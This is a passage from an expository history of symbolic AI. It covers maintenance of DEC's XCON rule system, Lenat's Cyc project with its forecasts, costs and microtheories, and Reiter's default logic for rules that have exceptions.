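The count also doesn't show that one rule can prevent another from firing. Suppose DEC introduces a unibus adaptor with a built-in regulator. An engineer copies the general power-supply rule and adds the condition that the module is the new adaptor. She expects this more specific rule to take priority, but the added condition is about the module, which the general rule already matches, so her rule matches no additional items. The new board is still a unibus adaptor, so if the order includes an H7101 regulator, the old adaptor rule matches one more item than hers. The engine selects the old rule and installs a regulator that the machine doesn't need. If there is no H7101, the rule that supplies missing regulators may add one to the customer's order. To make her rule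 work, the engineer has to find and edit two old rules that were correct until the new product appeared.

In 1980, McDermott reported that changing rules rarely had harmful side effects, and that these usually stayed within one subtask. Subtasks averaged about eight rules, few enough for an engineer to read them all. He also added the features DEC asked for later that year with almost no change to existing rules. His optimism was reasonable for a program of that size, but he had written most of it himself and could remember what the rules were for, while the DEC employees who inherited it had to work that out from the rules.

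### RIME

DEC responded with a new rule language, RIME, and began writing XCON's successor in it. RIME sorted rules by their role in a problem-solving method and made control explicit, so engineers stated what should happen next instead of relying on conflict resolution to produce the right order. Ending a subtask became a separate step, so engineers no longer had to give the ending rule fewer conditions than all the others to preserve the order.

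*Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* makes a similar case for a different system, in which each rule only calls a named function and the functions contain the knowledge about special cases. Its argument is that rules become more predictable when explicit control replaces implicit conflict resolution. This would help the engineer with the new adaptor, but not with the wrong cable length, because the repeater decision would still depend on a number recorded by another rule. Finding everything that depends on a changed rule is a separate problem, and truth maintenance systems address part of it.

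Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential to make XCON easier to maintain while DEC was still writing the new version. One of the three, Judy Bachant, had worked on XCON and also wrote about RIME, so she knew the problem unusually well but was not an outside judge. Their assessment is good evidence that DEC took the problem seriously enough to replace the language of a working program. It can't show whether XCON would still be easy to maintain in RIME after another seven years of new products.

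### Whether XCON failed

XCON needed one substantial rewrite within two years and another within a decade. It was performing satisfactorily when DEC undertook the move to RIME, which the company paid for to make the program easier to change. Middlesex University's page, which blames the shortcomings of simple rule-based systems, therefore goes too far, at least for the move to RIME, in saying that expensive rewriting was necessary "to restore the operation of the system".

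The money seems to have been well spent, and Bobrow and colleagues thought so too. If an engineer cost DEC $100,000 a year (an invented figure, but generous for the time), the estimated savings of $25 million would have paid for 250 engineers. Even a tenth of those savings would have paid for 25, about twice the size of the original group. DEC also later built related programs, including one that helped salespeople choose components and another that helped customers prepare their sites. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, written by members of DEC's team, describes what they learned from a decade of this work, which suggests that the company did not see it as a failure.

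XCON had unusual advantages. DEC designed the products the rules described, so when a rule was wrong, someone in the company could usually find out what it should have been. Technicians tried to build a real machine from the program's diagrams, which exposed many mistakes quickly. Because each order was worth a lot of money, DEC could afford to pay people to correct a dozen rules a day, even for a task that covered only the assembly of its own computers.

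## Cyc: forty years of writing common sense by hand

XCON's rules described one company's products, while Lenat wanted Cyc to cover what nearly every adult takes for granted. For example, a person has to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. He hypothesized that once people had written enough of this knowledge by hand, a program could learn the rest by reading, and could eventually go beyond what people know by running experiments.

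Two earlier programs had led him to this idea. Yuxi Liu describes them in *Cyc: Obituary for the Greatest Monument to Logical AGI* (2025), a highly critical history of the project. AM, Lenat's doctoral project, started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb. It rediscovered prime numbers but later stopped producing interesting results. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb, but it stalled too. Lenat concluded that such programs needed a large stock of general knowledge.

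Reading had the same problem. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police. If "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. Lenat thought word statistics could never settle such questions, but that a few facts about police and demonstrators would make them trivial. A program therefore needed common sense in order to read, and it couldn't get common sense from books until it could read them. He planned to have people write roughly a million assertions by hand, which he called priming the pump. He expected natural language software and machine learning to start collecting further knowledge in the mid-1990s. He later wrote that he and Shepherd had known in 1984 that they had little chance of success, but saw no alternative.

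### One paragraph a day

In 1985, Lenat and colleagues published their original plan, which was to encode the articles in a one-volume desk encyclopedia. A small team would encode 400 articles, one of each distinct type. From 1988 to 1993, a staff of 10 to 50 would add the other 30,000 or so by copying the most similar article and editing the copy. For example, they could edit a copy of the entry for pewter to describe Britannia metal, a similar alloy. Lenat and colleagues estimated a total of about 150 person-years at one paragraph per person per day, which is right if a typical article has one paragraph and a person works 200 days a year.

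Their first article, on the fuel coke, suggests why a paragraph might take a day. It describes coke as a hard, gray, porous fuel left over when coal is heated without air. The team stored this in a frame, a record about one thing with labelled slots for its properties. The color slot held "gray" and the hardness slot held "high", but coke is hard only compared with other solid fuels, so the team had to replace the hardness slot with one that recorded the comparison. Then they wrote down what the article took for granted, such as that a fuel normally gets used up and that people run an industrial process only if they value its outputs more than its inputs.

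Even the sentence "Grebes have small wings" had six possible meanings. In the encyclopedia, it meant that a grebe's wings are smaller relative to its body than those of other water birds.

The plan depended on this work getting easier. In late 1985 a typical article still required dozens of new common-sense frames. The team guessed that after a few thousand articles, the rate would settle at about one new frame for every ten. This was a good test of the plan, because a rate that stayed high would mean that common sense was much larger than they had assumed. But the team changed its method before completing the encyclopedia. By about 1990, according to Liu, Lenat had decided that his staff should write down what encyclopedias leave out rather than what they contain. His 1995 progress report gives the numbers of concepts and assertions, but not the rate at which new text required new common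 sense.

### Four forecasts

The 1985 and 1995 forecasts below come from Lenat's papers. The other forecasts and the later figures come from Liu's history, which draws on Lenat's books, talks and interviews.

| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Staff would encode about 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993 | The team switched to writing the common sense that articles leave out |
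| 1990 | Cyc would have enough knowledge by 1995 to start learning by reading | In 1995 Lenat described Cyc as still moving toward that point |
| 1995 | Lenat's hopes for language understanding and machine learning in the next ten years were "very high" | In 2006, reviewers judged about half the output of a system for translating English into Cyc's language to be correct |
| 2001 | Internet volunteers would add 10 million assertions in 2002, Cyc would have 100 million by 2007, and by 2011 it would have learned everything people know | Cyc had about 15 million assertions in 2015 |

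In 2015 Lenat said the pump was 95 percent primed, and the next year he spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc. Yet in 2023 he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that people still checked every new assertion before it entered the knowledge base. These reviewers checked whether it was correct as a general rule, whether it was general enough, and which contexts it belonged in.

The 2006 result was so damaging to the plan because of that checking. If half of a program's translations are wrong and no one knows which half, someone who understands Cyc's language has to read them all. Automatic reading may then save typing, but it still requires a knowledge engineer's judgment. The knowledge base kept growing, but not through the automatic reading that was supposed to speed it up.

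### Twelve minutes or eighty

Lenat reported that by 1995 the project had used a person-century of work and produced about a million hand-written assertions. At 2,000 working hours a year, a person-century is 200,000 hours, so each assertion took 12 minutes on average. Lenat later gave a much higher figure, about 80 minutes per rule. At that rate, a million assertions would have taken roughly 670 person-years.

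The 80 minutes include working out what the rule should say and then testing and debugging it. That work can't explain much of the gap, because the person-century should include it too. A more likely explanation is that most assertions were much simpler than the rules Lenat had in mind. About a thousand of them were of the form "Surgeons are doctors".

A later project supports this explanation. From 2004 to 2008, Cycorp, the company Lenat formed in 1995 to continue the work, built a database about terrorism on top of Cyc. A lightly trained specialist could fill in forms to add up to 100 assertions an hour, or one every 36 seconds. These were simple facts, such as the year a group was founded. If a rule took 80 minutes and every other assertion took 36 seconds, an average of 12 minutes would mean that about one assertion in seven was a rule. Simple facts probably took longer to enter with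 the tools of the early 1990s, so the share of rules was probably smaller.

The number of assertions is also a poor measure of how much Cyc could work out. Its knowledge base had one general assertion that any two occupations are largely separate unless one is a kind of the other. With a thousand occupations, this replaces about a million assertions (1,000 × 999) like "Surgeons are rarely masons". Lenat called the exact number of assertions a red herring for this reason. Writing out the million would have made Cyc look nearly twice as large without adding anything it couldn't already derive.

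With that caution, Liu's 2025 figures are 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, which is 8 minutes of work and just under $7 per assertion. The average time over the whole project was therefore only somewhat less than the 12 minutes of its first decade, and the total labour was more than 13 times that in the 1985 plan.

Liu also estimates that the cost per assertion fell from $5 in 1990–2010 to about $0.70 after 2015. Both figures are below the overall average, so they can't account for all the spending. The fall could mean that a large knowledge base made new entries easier to add, as Lenat had predicted. It could also reflect a change in the kind of work. Translating an existing rule is much easier than working out unwritten common sense, and Liu points out that many of the later assertions probably came from commercial work, where clients had already written down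 their business rules.

### Why frames gave way to logic

Frames had seemed natural for an encyclopedia, because an article is usually about one thing. But a slot connects that thing to a value, and "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" connects three things. A knowledge engineer could put a "between" slot in the frame for Austin and fill it with a pair of cities, but the engine would then need special instructions for handling pairs. In logic, the relation simply takes three arguments:

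$$\text{between}(\text{Austin}, \text{Dallas}, \text{San Antonio})$$

"Every married person married someone" is awkward for a different reason, because it says that a spouse exists without saying who it is. Logic has symbols for "every" (∀) and "some" (∃):

$$\forall x\,\bigl(\text{married}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\;\text{marriedTo}(x, y)\bigr)$$

This reads: for every *x*, if *x* is married, then there is some *y* to whom *x* is married.

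Beliefs and wishes are harder to represent because they put one statement inside another. To record that the cook thinks the guests wanted potato salad, a knowledge base has to represent what the guests wanted without asserting that they got it, and what the cook thinks without asserting that she is right. Lenat also wanted assertions about other assertions, such as who had entered a rule and when, which would have helped DEC's maintainers.

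Cyc's developers therefore moved to first-order predicate calculus, the standard logic of "every" and "some", and extended it to handle cases like these. The change required a large rewrite around 1990, and the team had to re-enter its knowledge in the new language. Lenat thought people working on a long project had to be willing to make such changes. The new language also made inference harder.

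### A hundredth of a point

Each assertion in Cyc originally had a numeric certainty factor, like the rules in MYCIN. Lenat gave the example of the likelihood that you can see someone's nose but not their heart. That likelihood is obviously high, and a knowledge engineer might enter 0.99982, but she would be making up most of the digits.

Made-up digits matter when two assertions conflict. Suppose one writer gives 0.97 to "people at a picnic are outdoors", and another, who has never seen that assertion, gives 0.96 to "people who are asleep are indoors". If someone falls asleep at a picnic, the engine correctly concludes that he is outdoors, but only because of a 0.01 difference that nobody chose. If a third writer later raises the second number to 0.98 to fix a problem with hotel guests, the engine will wrongly conclude that the person asleep at the picnic is indoors.

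Lenat wrote that builders of expert systems had adjusted the fourth and fifth decimal places of the numbers attached to their rules so that one rule would slightly override another. This became unmanageable when dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc's developers dropped the numbers except where they had real statistics. They treated each assertion as true by default and, where it mattered, added a separate assertion that one was less likely than another. The engine then collected the arguments for and against a conclusion and compared them.

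Lenat was objecting to people inventing numbers independently of one another. His objection doesn't show that probabilities are unsuitable for a large knowledge base, and it applies much less to the scientist AI, which would get its probabilities from training.

### Turning off the general reasoner

An inference engine is complete if it can derive everything that follows logically from its knowledge base. Designers want completeness, an expressive language and reasonable speed, but they can't have all three. For logics as rich as the one Cyc's developers chose, no program can derive every valid conclusion. Lenat gave up completeness to get expressiveness and reasonable speed.

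His team wrote many small reasoners, each of which handled one pattern quickly. Consider the Chevrolet with measles. Suppose the knowledge base includes these assertions:

1. Nothing is both an artifact and a living thing.
2. Every car is an artifact.
3. This Chevrolet is a car.

To find out whether the Chevrolet is alive, a general theorem prover might try every assertion that mentions cars or living things, possibly thousands of them. A reasoner built for categories only has to follow the links upward from the Chevrolet to "car" and then to "artifact". It finds that nothing can be both an artifact and a living thing, so it answers no. That reasoner couldn't work out why Wellington was sad when Napoleon died, but other reasoners could work on that.

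In Lenat's account, Cyc had two such specialised representations in 1986, each with its own reasoner, 20 by 1990, and eventually more than 1,100. At first the general prover remained available for questions that the specialised reasoners couldn't answer. By 2007, Cycorp's staff had noticed that the system ran faster without it, and in 2010 they turned it off completely.

This seems to have been a sensible engineering decision, since a prover that runs out of time is no use to a customer. But it weakened one of the main attractions of readable knowledge. Someone could read all three assertions about the Chevrolet, agree that the conclusion follows, and still not know whether Cyc would reach it, because that depended on whether one of the reasoners covered the pattern. If Cyc gave no answer, it might be missing a fact, or it might have every fact it needed but no quick way to combine them.

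The reasoners also needed knowledge engineers. When Cyc took too long to answer a question, staff asked a human expert how to solve it quickly, then wrote down the shortcut as new assertions or sometimes as a new reasoner. Lenat had hoped Cyc would relieve the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, but his staff had to acquire knowledge about how to reason as well as facts about the world.

### What outsiders could check

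Few outsiders got to examine Cyc closely. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited in 1994. His report includes "A girl is on a white lounge chair", one of only four English sentences Liu could find that the developers had translated into Cyc's language. All four were fairly simple. The first and third are twelve years apart, and the reports from those years should have included a harder sentence if Cyc could handle one, although Cycorp was secretive and may not have published its best work.

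Cycorp released two reduced versions, OpenCyc in 2001 and later ResearchCyc for academics, but had withdrawn both by about 2019. Liu found no substantial application of either. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who were sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Several organisations had evaluated it but kept the results private.

The sentences about the police and the demonstrators would have made a good public test. Researchers later assembled many pairs like them into a benchmark, the Winograd schema challenge. Lenat often said that only a system with real common sense could handle such sentences, but Cycorp never published a score for Cyc.

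Customers used Cyc for practical work. One early prototype looked for nonsense in company databases, such as employees hired before they were born or listed as their own emergency contacts. A similar check could have caught the impossible job history in the car-loan application. Later customers included the Cleveland Clinic, Goldman Sachs and several US government agencies. Lenat said in 2005 that government work had provided about half of Cycorp's revenue since 1996.

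The Cleveland project is the best evidence that common sense written for one purpose can be useful for another. It helped medical researchers find patients who met certain criteria, such as having received a particular type of heart valve. A researcher typed a query in restricted English, then picked the intended meaning from Cyc's suggestions. Lenat said in 2019 that the project had needed about 120,000 new assertions, and that 95 percent of the assertions used to answer the queries were already in Cyc. This would be impressive reuse, but the figure comes from Lenat's own presentation. It also doesn't show whether the clinic needed the existing assertions, or whether a smaller program written only for heart surgery would have done as well.

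Former employees disagreed about this too. In an online discussion that Liu quotes, some praised Cyc's inference technology and said it had profitable commercial uses. Others suspected that much of what customers paid for was programmers writing a special solution inside Cyc for each client. The comments are anonymous, so they are weak evidence, but Cycorp published too little for anyone to settle the matter.

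### Failure, or a missing half

In 2015, the machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". Davis noted the following year that Domingos had little use for hand-written knowledge in general, but that many specialists in knowledge representation more or less agreed with him about Cyc. Davis thought Cycorp could improve its reputation by choosing any task it liked and showing that Cyc was clearly good at it. Ten years later, Liu also concluded that Cyc had failed, because it had neither become generally intelligent nor begun to learn on its own.

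Lenat and Marcus defended the approach in their 2023 paper. They argued that a trustworthy AI system needs explicit knowledge in an expressive language and the ability to reason through many steps, and that language models were weak at this. They thought Cyc had half of what was needed but lacked the other half, the ability to understand ordinary language. They suggested that language models might supply that ability, and acknowledged that ChatGPT and Google's Bard often understood ordinary language better than Cyc did.

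Liu makes good use of this concession. For decades Lenat had argued that a program couldn't learn to understand language without first having a large stock of common sense, and he had dismissed attempts to train neural networks from scratch as a search for a free lunch. By 2023 he was hoping that networks trained without Cyc would do Cyc's reading for it. His hypothesis therefore failed, because Cyc still could not read well with 30 million assertions, and other programs learned to read better without them.

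Neither result shows that the assertions were false or useless. By Lenat's account, Cycorp was profitable and never went into debt, so Cyc did better as a business than its reputation suggests. But Lenat thought writing common sense by hand was practical because, under the hypothesis, people would only have to write the first part. Without the hypothesis, Cycorp had the same problem as XCON, but on a subject that no single company controlled.

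Lenat died in 2023. Cycorp was still advertising its technology in 2025, when Liu wrote to ask who led the company, how large the knowledge base was and whether anyone had tested it on public benchmarks. The company didn't reply.

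## Cyc's microtheories: keeping contradictory statements apart

In classical logic, one contradiction is enough to prove any statement whatever. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. Suppose one person encodes the novel *Dracula* and another encodes zoology, so that a knowledge base contains both "Vampires exist" and "Vampires do not exist". The proof takes three lines:

1. Vampires exist, and vampires do not exist. (Both assertions are in the knowledge base.)
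2. Vampires exist, or the potato salad is safe to eat. (An "or" statement is true if either part is true, and line 1 includes the first part.)
3. The potato salad is safe to eat. (Line 1 also rules out vampires, which leaves only the other part of line 2.)

The same three lines would prove that the salad is unsafe. In practice, an inference engine is unlikely to use statements about vampires to answer a question about salad, and Cyc's engine compared arguments for and against a conclusion instead of accepting the first proof it found. A more likely problem is that a question about vampires could get either answer, depending on which assertion the engine used.

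### Why a large knowledge base contradicts itself

A million assertions form about 500 billion pairs. If only one pair in a billion conflicted (a made-up rate for illustration), the knowledge base would contain 500 contradictions. Some contradictions arise only when three or more assertions are combined, so checking every pair would miss them. For a logic as expressive as Cyc's, no program can confirm in every case that a knowledge base is consistent.

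Two conflicting assertions can both be right, so deleting one is often the wrong repair. *Common Sense Reasoning* gives the example of a father who tells his child that Dracula is a vampire and then that vampires don't exist. The first statement is about fiction and the second is about the real world. Similarly, a knowledge base might need both everyday physics and a more exact theory that conflicts with it.

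Most assertions depend on circumstances that their writers never mention. *The Dimensions of Context-Space* (Lenat, 1998) lists more than twenty hidden assumptions behind the rule "If it's raining outside, carry an umbrella." For example, the rule assumes that the person is going outdoors, has a free hand and isn't a baby, that the wind is weaker than a hurricane, that umbrellas have been invented, and that the rain isn't ammonia falling on Venus. Lenat compared feeling that the list is complete to a programmer's belief that he has found the last bug.

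By 1989 Cyc had more than 100,000 rules, and its developers were finding it hard to fit them all into one world. They divided the knowledge base into hundreds of contexts, which they called microtheories.

### True in a context

The developers wrote

$$\text{ist}(c, p)$$

to mean that statement *p* is true in context *c*. R. V. Guha, who did most of the work of building contexts into Cyc, set out the theory in his 1991 Stanford thesis, *Contexts: A Formalization and Some Applications*. John McCarthy, a pioneer of the use of logic in AI, was working on the same problem and later adopted Guha's notation.

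McCarthy was interested in how much a context lets people leave out. His *Notes on contexts (for CYC)* (1990) uses the example of stacked blocks. If block A is above B, and B is above C, then A is above C. Blocks move, so a careful logician would have to specify the situation *s* in every part of the rule:

$$\forall s\,x\,y\,z\,\bigl(\text{holds}(\text{above}(x,y),s) \land \text{holds}(\text{above}(y,z),s) \rightarrow \text{holds}(\text{above}(x,z),s)\bigr)$$

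Inside a context that already fixes the situation, she can write transitive(above) and stop.

Contexts also block the vampire proof. Line 1 of the proof requires "Vampires exist" and "Vampires do not exist" to be in the same context, but the first is true in the *Dracula* context and the second in the zoology context. The two statements don't conflict, just as "It is noon in London" doesn't conflict with "It is not noon in Tokyo".

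A relation called genlMt links a context to a more general one, and the specialised context inherits the general one's assertions. For example, a context for baseball games inherits what is true of sporting events. Without inheritance, people would have to enter the same general knowledge thousands of times. A context can inherit from several others. Every context inherits from BaseKB, the most general one, so Lenat wanted very little in it.

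The developers gave up on making the whole knowledge base consistent. They required consistency only among the assertions in a context and those it inherits, although a specialised context may override a general default. A context for a museum exhibition about bats and Dracula therefore couldn't simply inherit from both zoology and the novel, because it would then contain both contradictory statements about vampires.

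### Noses in the dark

In 1995 Lenat illustrated contexts with the assertion that you can usually see people's noses. In total darkness, you can't see anything. Three microtheories, with names and details invented here, can hold both assertions:

- **PeopleMt:** Every person has a nose. Ann and Bob are people, and they are standing face to face.
- **WellLitMt**, which inherits from PeopleMt: People who are face to face can see each other's noses. This context assumes that there is enough light and that everyone is sighted.
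- **DarknessMt**, which also inherits from PeopleMt: Nobody can see anything. This context assumes total darkness.

The engine answers a question using the assertions in the context where someone asks it, plus any that this context inherits.

| Context of the question | Does Bob have a nose? | Can Ann see Bob's nose? |
|---|---|---|
| WellLitMt | Yes | Yes |
| DarknessMt | Yes | No |
| PeopleMt | Yes | No answer |

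A query about seeing returns no answer in PeopleMt because a general context doesn't inherit assertions from its specialised ones. If a knowledge engineer had added the assertion about seeing noses to PeopleMt, DarknessMt would have inherited it, and the engine would have had to resolve the conflict.

The table works only if whoever asks picks the right row. If Ann switches off the lamp and someone asks again in WellLitMt, the engine still concludes that she can see Bob's nose. Its reasoning is valid, and the context contains no contradiction to reveal the mistake.

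### Carrying the assumptions along

Importing an assertion into a context that doesn't inherit it is called lifting. Any assumption that the new context doesn't share must be added to the assertion as a condition. For example, the assertion about noses becomes "If there is enough light and everyone is sighted, people who are face to face can see each other's noses" when it is lifted into DarknessMt. This is true even in the dark, because the condition about light isn't met.

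Lenat gave a more elaborate example. Suppose that in a context about infantry combat, which assumes that all the people are male soldiers, it is true that almost everyone over 30 has a wife. The correct wording elsewhere depends on which of these assumptions the new context shares:

| New context | Lifted assertion |
|---|---|
| Military, but not assumed to be male | Almost every man over 30 has a wife |
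| Assumed to be male, but not military | Almost every infantry soldier over 30 has a wife |
| Neither | Almost every male infantry soldier over 30 has a wife |

In principle, microtheories address the problem that Bobrow and colleagues found in expert systems, which had no record of where their knowledge stopped applying. Cyc had a microtheory called NormalPhysicalConditionsMt for assertions such as "Fluorine is a gas", which assume ordinary temperatures and pressures. The leftovers program's two-hour rule could go in a similar context for food at room temperature. Anyone who lifted the rule into a context about winter picnics would then have to add the temperature condition, so the rule would no longer apply to frozen potato salad.

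But lifting can only add assumptions that someone has written down, and Lenat reported that Cyc's developers had done very little of this. Lifting took so much computation that the system allowed only trivial special cases of it, so the developers had little immediate reason to write down a context's assumptions.

Even a complete list would not have been enough, because assertions in the same context can depend on different assumptions. Lenat compared the umbrella rule with "If it's raining outside, wipe your feet on the mat." Carrying an umbrella requires the use of your arms, while wiping your feet requires the use of your feet. If the context lists both as shared assumptions, lifting the umbrella rule into another context adds a condition about feet, and the rule no longer covers someone in an electric wheelchair who could carry an umbrella. Lenat's remedy was to attach such conditions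 to individual rules as exceptions, which meant writing more assertions.

Separating assertions into contexts can also hide knowledge that the engine needs. Suppose the two-hour rule is in a context about food safety, and the fact that the salad has stood out for three hours is in a context about Saturday's picnic. A third context, about the guests' health, inherits the rule but not the fact. If someone asks in that third context whether the salad is safe, the engine can't conclude that it is unsafe, although the knowledge base contains both the rule and the fact. Lenat listed failures of this kind among the main faults of the first version of contexts.

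### Finding the right place

Lenat thought Cyc would not have existed without contexts. They made assertions shorter, because writers could leave out shared assumptions, and they let the engine skip most of the knowledge base when it answered a question. Writers could also find a similar assertion nearby, copy it and edit it.

He also admitted that the effort of choosing a context had offset the time saved in entering knowledge. Placing an assertion could take longer than writing it. A careless choice led to wrong answers or unused knowledge, and someone then had to trace the problem to the misplaced assertion.

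Writers could avoid the choice by putting large batches of assertions into a few general contexts, and Lenat complained that they did. He suggested about 1,000 assertions per context as a manageable number and named HumanActivitiesMt as one of the contexts that had grown too large. *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology* (Forbus, 2019) describes a version of that microtheory that still had over 2,000 facts.

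Very small contexts have the opposite problem. Lenat's rule of thumb was that a knowledge base of *n* assertions should have about √*n* contexts, each with about √*n* assertions. By that rule, a million assertions would need about 1,000 contexts. If every assertion had its own context, finding one among a million would take about 20 choices, even with an ideal menu that halved the possibilities at each step.

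### Twelve settings

Lenat proposed in 1998 that writers should describe a context by its position on twelve dimensions instead of searching for its name. His group had listed more than 100 possible dimensions and repeatedly merged the two most closely related.

| Dimension | What the writer specifies |
|---|---|
| Absolute time | A particular period, such as the 1920s |
| Type of time | A kind of occasion, such as just after eating |
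| Absolute place | A particular location, such as Paris |
| Type of place | A kind of location, such as in bed |
| Culture | The language, religion, age group or wealth of the people involved |
| Sophistication and security | Who already has this knowledge, and who could get it |
| Topic | The subject and its uses |
| Granularity | Which details to ignore |
| Modality | Who believes the content or wants it to be true |
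| Argument preference | How to choose between conflicting arguments |
| Justification | Whether the content rests on proof, observation, faith or something else |
| "Let's" | Local assumptions, such as "Let X be a person" |

A writer defining a context about daytime driving in rural America in the 1920s might need to set only the two dimensions of time, the two of place and the topic. She could usually copy the settings from a similar assertion and adjust one or two. The program could also suggest some settings. If a new assertion mentioned a car, for instance, the program could rule out any period before cars were invented.

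With only ten values on each of its twelve dimensions, the scheme distinguishes a trillion contexts (10¹²), most of which would never need a name. But Lenat decided against a dimension for physical conditions such as temperature and pressure, so writers would still have to state these as separate assumptions. Temperature is the condition that matters at the January picnic, and a writer who filled in all twelve settings for the two-hour rule could still forget to mention that it applies at room temperature.

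Lenat expected the scheme to "catalyze and revolutionize" both knowledge entry and inference. His paper presented a design with worked examples, but no measurements of how much time the new method saved.

### Twenty thousand microtheories

Cyc had hundreds of contexts in 1989 and, according to Lenat, thousands by 1998. Outsiders could later examine them in ResearchCyc, the version released to academics. In *Experiences Using the ResearchCyc Upper Level Ontology* (2007), Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran reported problems using ResearchCyc to improve web queries. In a 2010 study, the same researchers counted more than 20,000 microtheories, with inheritance chains up to 50 levels deep. They reported that placing one assertion took minutes of a trained ontologist's time.

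Cyc took about 8 minutes of work per assertion over the whole project, so a few minutes spent on placement would be a large share of that time. The comparison is rough because the average includes many simple facts. Still, the 2010 finding suggests that placement remained slow even for trained people twelve years after Lenat's proposal.

The depth also makes mistakes harder to see. An assertion placed near the top of a 50-level chain reaches every context below it. A writer checking what is true in a context near the bottom may have to look through dozens of others, each of which can inherit from several more.

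Better menus might not be enough to solve this. The computational linguist Graeme Hirst argued in 1997 that logicians such as McCarthy treated contexts as containers that a reasoner can enter and leave, without defending that assumption. He thought the notion of context didn't allow this. The umbrella and doormat examples support part of his objection, since two rules in the same container can apply to different people. Lenat's dimensions also moved partly away from containers, because they describe where each assertion holds. An engineer can still use containers to organize assertions without believing that they capture what context is, but someone has to decide which container each assertion belongs in.

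A knowledge engineer can file assertions into contexts in advance and correct the filing later. Questions are harder, because someone has to choose a context for each new situation. Suppose the two-hour rule is filed in its room-temperature context. A user at the January picnic who asks about the potato salad will still get the same bad advice that the leftovers program gave. An engineer who investigates can now find a recorded assumption that was false at the picnic, which is an improvement over a rule with no recorded limits. But to avoid the mistake, either the user or the program has to notice that the cold matters, and that takes the common sense that was missing before.

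Microtheories also can't separate contradictory assertions that belong in the same context. The two assertions that disagree about whether someone asleep at a picnic is outdoors both belong in a context about everyday life, so the engine still has to determine which one overrides the other.

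## Nonmonotonic logics: rules that have exceptions

"People at a picnic are outdoors" and "people who are asleep are indoors" are sensible assertions if they allow exceptions. Classical logic makes exceptions difficult to handle because it is monotonic, meaning that a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one. If "Tweety is a bird" is enough to prove that Tweety flies, it is still enough after someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. In the late 1970s, several researchers began to design nonmonotonic logics, in which a new premise can remove a conclusion.

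### Why "birds fly" is not about all birds

Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default*, tried the obvious ways of putting "birds fly" into ordinary logic. The first uses three statements:

1. Every bird flies.
2. Every penguin is a bird.
3. No penguin flies.

Reiter called these inconsistent. Strictly speaking, they imply that there are no penguins, so the contradiction appears when someone adds the first one.

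The other way is to list the exceptions (every bird flies if it is not a penguin, not an ostrich, and so on), but nobody can finish the list. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, made this point in a 1982 address, according to McCarthy's reply, *A Bird Can Fly* (1982). Minsky's exceptions included dead birds, and he thought that even nonmonotonic logic was unsuitable for common sense. A rule about the everyday world depends on more conditions than anyone can write down, a difficulty McCarthy called the qualification problem. Lenat's list of assumptions behind the umbrella rule is a good example.

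Even a complete list of exceptions wouldn't solve the problem. If a program is given only the fact that Tweety is a bird, it can't prove that Tweety isn't a penguin or an ostrich, so it can't conclude that Tweety flies. The rule would be useless when nothing else is known about a bird, which is the case it was meant for.

People rely on a simple kind of default when they read a timetable. If an airline's timetable lists no direct flight from Vancouver to Moscow, they conclude that there isn't one. Reiter called this the closed world assumption. Without it, an airline that serves 100 cities with 300 direct routes (invented figures) would have to list the 9,600 routes it doesn't fly. But the assumption is safe only if the timetable is complete. If someone forgot to enter a flight to Chicago, a program using this assumption would wrongly conclude that the flight doesn't exist.

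### Default logic

Reiter's general solution, in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979), which appeared in a journal in 1980, was to add a new kind of rule to classical logic. A default has three parts:

$$\frac{\alpha : \beta}{\gamma}$$

Here α is the prerequisite, β the justification and γ the conclusion. If α holds and β is consistent with everything else the program believes, the program concludes γ. The default for birds is:

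$$\frac{\text{bird}(x) : \text{flies}(x)}{\text{flies}(x)}$$

In words, if *x* is a bird, and nothing implies that *x* doesn't fly, conclude that *x* flies.

The difficulty is in the word "everything". The justification has to be consistent with all the program's eventual conclusions, including ones it hasn't reached yet. Reiter's way around this was to start with a guess at the full set of conclusions, *E*, and then try to rebuild it from the facts. Thomas and Vollmer, in *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics*, give the construction as:

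$$E_0 = W, \qquad E_{i+1} = \text{Th}(E_i) \cup \left\{\gamma \;\middle|\; \frac{\alpha : \beta}{\gamma} \in D,\; \alpha \in E_i,\; \neg\beta \notin E\right\}$$

*W* contains the facts and the rules without exceptions, *D* contains the defaults, and Th(*E*ᵢ) is everything that follows from *E*ᵢ in classical logic. Each step adds the conclusion of every default whose prerequisite is already present, unless the guess *E* contradicts the default's justifications. If the steps together produce exactly *E*, then *E* is an extension.

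Suppose the only fact is that Tweety is a bird. If the guess is that Tweety flies, nothing in it contradicts the default's justification, so the construction adds that Tweety flies, which matches the guess. If the guess leaves out flying, the default still applies and adds it, so the result doesn't match and the guess fails. The only extension is the one in which Tweety flies.

If we then add that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies, every extension must contain "Tweety does not fly", which contradicts the default's justification. The default no longer applies, so we lose the earlier conclusion that Tweety flies without editing the rule about birds.

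The rule about penguins should probably also be a default, since a penguin in the hold of an aircraft is, in a sense, flying. If it is, either default can apply first and block the other, so there are two extensions, and Tweety flies in one of them. XCON's engine would have selected the more specific rule automatically, but default logic does not rank defaults by specificity. Someone has to rewrite the justification of the bird default as "*x* flies and *x* is not a penguin".

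Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, found that this problem is general. Defaults that look fine individually can interact to produce unwanted conclusions, and fixing this often means rewriting the defaults. An engineer who adds penguins may therefore have to edit the rule about birds, much as the engineer with the new power adaptor had to edit XCON's old rules.

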